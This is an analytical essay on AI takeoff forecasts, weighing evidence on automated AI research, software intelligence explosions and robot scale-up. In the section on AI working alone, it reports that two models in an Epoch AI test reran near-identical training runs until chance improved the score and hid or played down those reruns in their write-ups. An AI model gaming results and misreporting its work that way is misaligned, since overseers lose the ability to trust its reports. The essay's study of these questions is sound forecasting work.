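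### What each side can fairly cite

A sceptic about short timelines can fairly point out that early AI researchers overlooked some requirements. They expected the ideas behind chess programs to produce common sense as well, much as someone today might expect judgment to follow from programming ability. The sceptic can also point out that, among the weapons GAO reviewed, those with immature technologies overran their cost estimates by far more than the others. That is a good reason to add time to any plan that depends on something nobody has yet achieved.

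The molecular assembler is a weaker precedent for AI because nobody could build a rough version and improve it. Companies can sell an AI model at almost any level of ability, and they can test a change to it in days or weeks.

People who expect AI soon can cite the strong record of computing forecasts in Albright's review. They can also point out that neural networks supplied several abilities that researchers had once counted as separate inventions. Ten things that AI lacks today might therefore require only two or three advances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted in 2023 that they could not tell whether AI's algorithms lacked one major thing or several.

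Forecasts based on measured trends also did much better than those based on expert opinion in Mullins's collection. This is only modest evidence for favoring METR's trend over the panel's medians, because nearly all her expert forecasts came from one study and about half of the trend forecasts missed.

Kurzweil's forecast of computer speed in 2019 is a more specific warning, because he assumed that growth would itself speed up and his forecast was far too high. The project's earliest central date, February 2027, comes from a model in which AI speeds up its own development. Its simpler extrapolation, which leaves out any further speed-up, gives July or September. Unlike Kurzweil, METR has measured a recent acceleration, but the measurement does not show how long it will last.

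It should be possible to score the project's main forecast by January 2028, but people may still disagree about the result. The milestone depends on whether a company "would rather" give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from evidence that the companies can redact.

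## What the record implies for AI takeoff arguments

Once AI can do AI research, progress could speed up slightly or enormously. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or the speed of that change. A forecast of a fast takeoff is a convergence forecast because it depends on several advances following one another quickly, including some in industries where progress has been slow.

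### The chain of events

Arguments for a fast takeoff usually have four links:

1. AI automates AI research.
2. AI software then improves much faster than it does now, even without more chips.
3. AI passes human experts in nearly every field.
4. Robots, factories and new physical technologies follow soon afterwards.

In *AI 2027*, the first three links take nine months. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined that a superhuman programmer would make AI research five times as fast in March 2027, and that a superintelligence would make it 2,000 times as fast by December. In their scenario, robots and new factories spread during 2028 in special economic zones with few regulations.

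Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, has examined the links separately. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether AI could keep accelerating by improving its own algorithms on existing chips. Better software makes AI better at research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of cumulative research effort.

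If that ratio is 1, the second doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the first. By then the AI researchers are also twice as productive, so both doublings take the same time. The table extends this reasoning to other ratios, assuming that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes six months.

| Software doublings per doubling of research | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
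|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Eth and Davidson thought past data suggested that the feedback could outpace the growing difficulty. But nobody has measured the ratio precisely enough to rule out either 0.7, which gives 27 years, or 1.2, which gives three.

Eth and Davidson also considered two practical obstacles: training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing ideas often takes a lot of computing. Better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for both in the past, so they suggested that training runs and experiments could speed up along with everything else. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Both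 thresholds are far below the 2,000-fold speed-up in *AI 2027*.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI could improve software, design better chips, or help to produce more chips. The two chip loops need factories, so they depend partly on the fourth link.

### Four requirements or one driver

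People who doubt a fast takeoff tend to see each link as another required advance. If each of the four links has an independent 70% chance, the chance of all four is 24%. People who expect a fast takeoff tend to see AI as a common driver, because once it has automated its own research it can work on the other links too. If success in the first link raises the chance of each later one to 90%, the chance of all four is 51% (0.7 × 0.9³).

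Each later link can still have a 70% chance overall, provided its chance is only 23% if the first link fails. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of each link but differ by a factor of two on the chance of the whole chain. But the chain cannot be more likely than its first link, so dependence cannot raise its chance above 70%. The driver may also help some links more than others. If it raises the second and third links to 90% but leaves the physical link at 70%, the chain has a 40% chance.

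The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo said that many of AI's present limitations, such as its need for huge amounts of data, would "melt away relatively quickly" once automated research sped up. Drexler had similar hopes for cheaper computing, which arrived without producing an assembler by the dates he gave. The comparison is not exact, because cheaper computing gave chemists a better tool, whereas automated research would also do the chemists' work.

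### Evidence on the first two links

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. That index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

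Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that a single jump followed by the old rate of progress could explain the data from public models alone, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

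Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights two METR findings that bear on the second link. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so the finding that matters most for takeoff is one of the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

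Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes far more than twice as much research work. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both more training compute and better software, so if only the software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better software takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing stays fixed, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of the work, so improving two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human staff grows only at the old rate.

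Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration points to superintelligence within a year.

The same calculation can support a slower forecast. If AI has multiplied researchers' work by ten and progress has only doubled, then a shortage of computing for experiments is already preventing most of the gain. Under the square-root rule, the work would have to grow a hundredfold for software to improve ten times as fast, and by more after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The speed-ups of hundreds or thousands of times in *AI 2027* would require AI to choose experiments much better as well as run them faster.

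### AI working alone

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how far AI could get alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which was to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

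OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have reached even this by copying earlier methods. Fable's method did not help. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups.

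Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

This was a hard test, because a published method is one of the ideas that worked, and many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to match it. The test also covered just one method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from a newsletter by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes two more cases. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected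 both results.

METR's and Epoch's results are compatible, because METR measured people working with AI and Epoch measured AI by itself. A company can double its speed while humans still pick the questions and catch the false claims. The first link in the takeoff chain requires AI to take over those jobs too, and the evidence for that is much weaker and is quickly becoming outdated. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic reported Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

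### From AI research to every other field

Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of its progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, and it can measure that. Persistent trial and error would therefore achieve a lot. Patel cites an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

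The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little sign yet of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. This reply is a good argument for the first link but helps less with the third, because success in a hospital or a courtroom is slow to measure and often disputed. Chess programs did not carry over to messier problems as early AI researchers had hoped, but neural networks have done much better, so the chess precedent is only a reason for caution.

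Automated researchers could also miss the best ideas if they test them only in small models. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between James Tillman and Tom Davidson, raises the point that some breakthroughs work well only in very large models. Their examples are the transformer and the "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each input. Researchers might reject both after a million small experiments. Davidson thought that neither a shortage of data nor AI that excels in the laboratory but disappoints outside it would stop an intelligence explosion.

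### Robots and factories

Even people who think the fourth link will follow expect it to be slower. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple what organisations produce, and moving people into manual jobs could double the workforce, for a total of about ten times today's physical output. In the second, robots in factories build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, including the atomically precise manufacturing that forecasters in the 1990s expected by now.

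The technologies behind the physical stages also improve more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and chips double in calculations per dollar about every two years, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. A robot also takes longer to build another robot than a program takes to improve a program.

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* explains the method, which uses input-output tables. These record what each industry buys from the others, so they can be used to estimate how fast an economy could copy itself if labour were free. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson argues that the case for runaway growth is stronger for industry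 than for software. One reason to think so is that building a second identical factory doubles production without any new idea, while repeating a discovery adds nothing.

These are estimates of growth after full automation. They do not cover how long it would take to develop robots that can do nearly every manual job, which full automation requires.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts 2025 production of humanoid robots at about 16,000, with output doubling every six months. The main bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and exactly. Their supply currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, although Epoch expects that limit to rise. If output kept doubling every six months, it would reach the current limit around the middle of 2028.

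The 40 million robots a year in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's scenario would be 2,500 times the 2025 figure. If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would reach that level in 2031. But new products nearly always grow fastest at the start, and robots of all types have been doubling only about every three years. At that rate, it would take until 2059. Neither date takes into account what the robots can do, and a factory can't profitably make millions of machines that are worse than the workers they replace.

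Driverless cars show how long a working technology can take to become common. Google began its project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and six years later it still did only a tiny share of the world's driving. Better AI helped throughout, but Waymo also had to build up a safety record on real roads, obtain permits and buy a fleet, which AI can only partly speed up.

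The hardware maker geohot makes the same complaint from experience in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026). Suppliers send the wrong part, a chip warps in the oven, a boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip factory takes three months to make a chip. In this account, human speed generally doesn't limit the work. Suppose developing a robot takes 24 months, half spent on design and half on waiting for parts and tests. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the project still takes just over 13 months. Even with instant design, it would take 12. Companies could reduce the waiting by paying for air freight or for tests of many versions at once, and better simulation would let them skip some tests.

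### The case for slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the products people build with them, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods that had been designed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

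This is a strong argument about the fourth link and the wider economy. It is weaker on the first two links, because AI companies do not need to persuade anyone else to adopt their models for research. According to figures that Patel quotes, the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 over the summer of 2026. Spending measures use rather than results, but this increase took months, while factories needed decades.

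Erdil accepts much of the argument for a fast takeoff but thinks one is less likely than Kokotajlo does. He defines a "software-only singularity" as AI using fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. He thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029 above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

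The gap looks smaller when each link is considered separately. A 50% chance of getting through the first three links requires an average probability of 79% for each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, while a 20% chance requires an average of 58%. Patel notes that the two men agreed their probabilities were not hugely different, and that the world needs a plan in either case. None of the historical cases is similar enough to AI research to settle whether a link's probability should be 58% or 79%.

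### Were researchers the scarce part?

People who expect a fast takeoff can make the same argument about every case in the historical record. Past advances all depended on human researchers, who were scarce and took decades to train. Those researchers went where there was money, so almost nobody worked on parts that had no use of their own, like the assembler's. Millions of AI researchers could work on all the required advances, and all the alternative routes, at the same time.

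In the waiting-time model, the four advances take 21 years on average when pursued side by side. If AI makes every search ten times as fast, that falls to about two years. But if half of each wait consists of experiments that do not speed up, it falls only to about 11 years.

History gives some support to both versions. More chemists would surely have helped the assembler. Apollo had plenty of workers, but its engineers still needed repeated full-scale tests to get one engine working reliably. Early AI had plenty of clever people but, as Moravec pointed out, too little computing power. Labour was one of several things in short supply, and the most important shortage varied from case to case.

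Comparing fields would be a good test of whether the main constraint was too few researchers or slow experiments. If it was too few researchers, AI should soon speed up work in neglected areas of chemistry and materials science almost as much as it speeds up software. If it was slow experiments, the gains should cluster in fields where a test takes minutes, and fields that need furnaces, clinics or test tracks should barely change.

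Within AI research, Cotra's model predicts that the boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. METR could check this by repeating its assessment. If progress slowed while AI did more of the work, it would suggest that the difficulty of finding ideas was growing faster than the boost from AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* provides another measure, with more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. A few tasks stuck near zero could delay the rest, and the ratings would show which ones. Owen and Bye also plan to expand and repeat their test of AI working alone.

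Some evidence on the physical link should come sooner. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry and do other simple tasks at roughly human speed. If this happens, it would show that AI was helping robots to catch up, though folding laundry is much simpler than building a factory. Tillman and Davidson think AI companies already have the data needed to settle the argument about the software links, and they discuss the case for publishing it.
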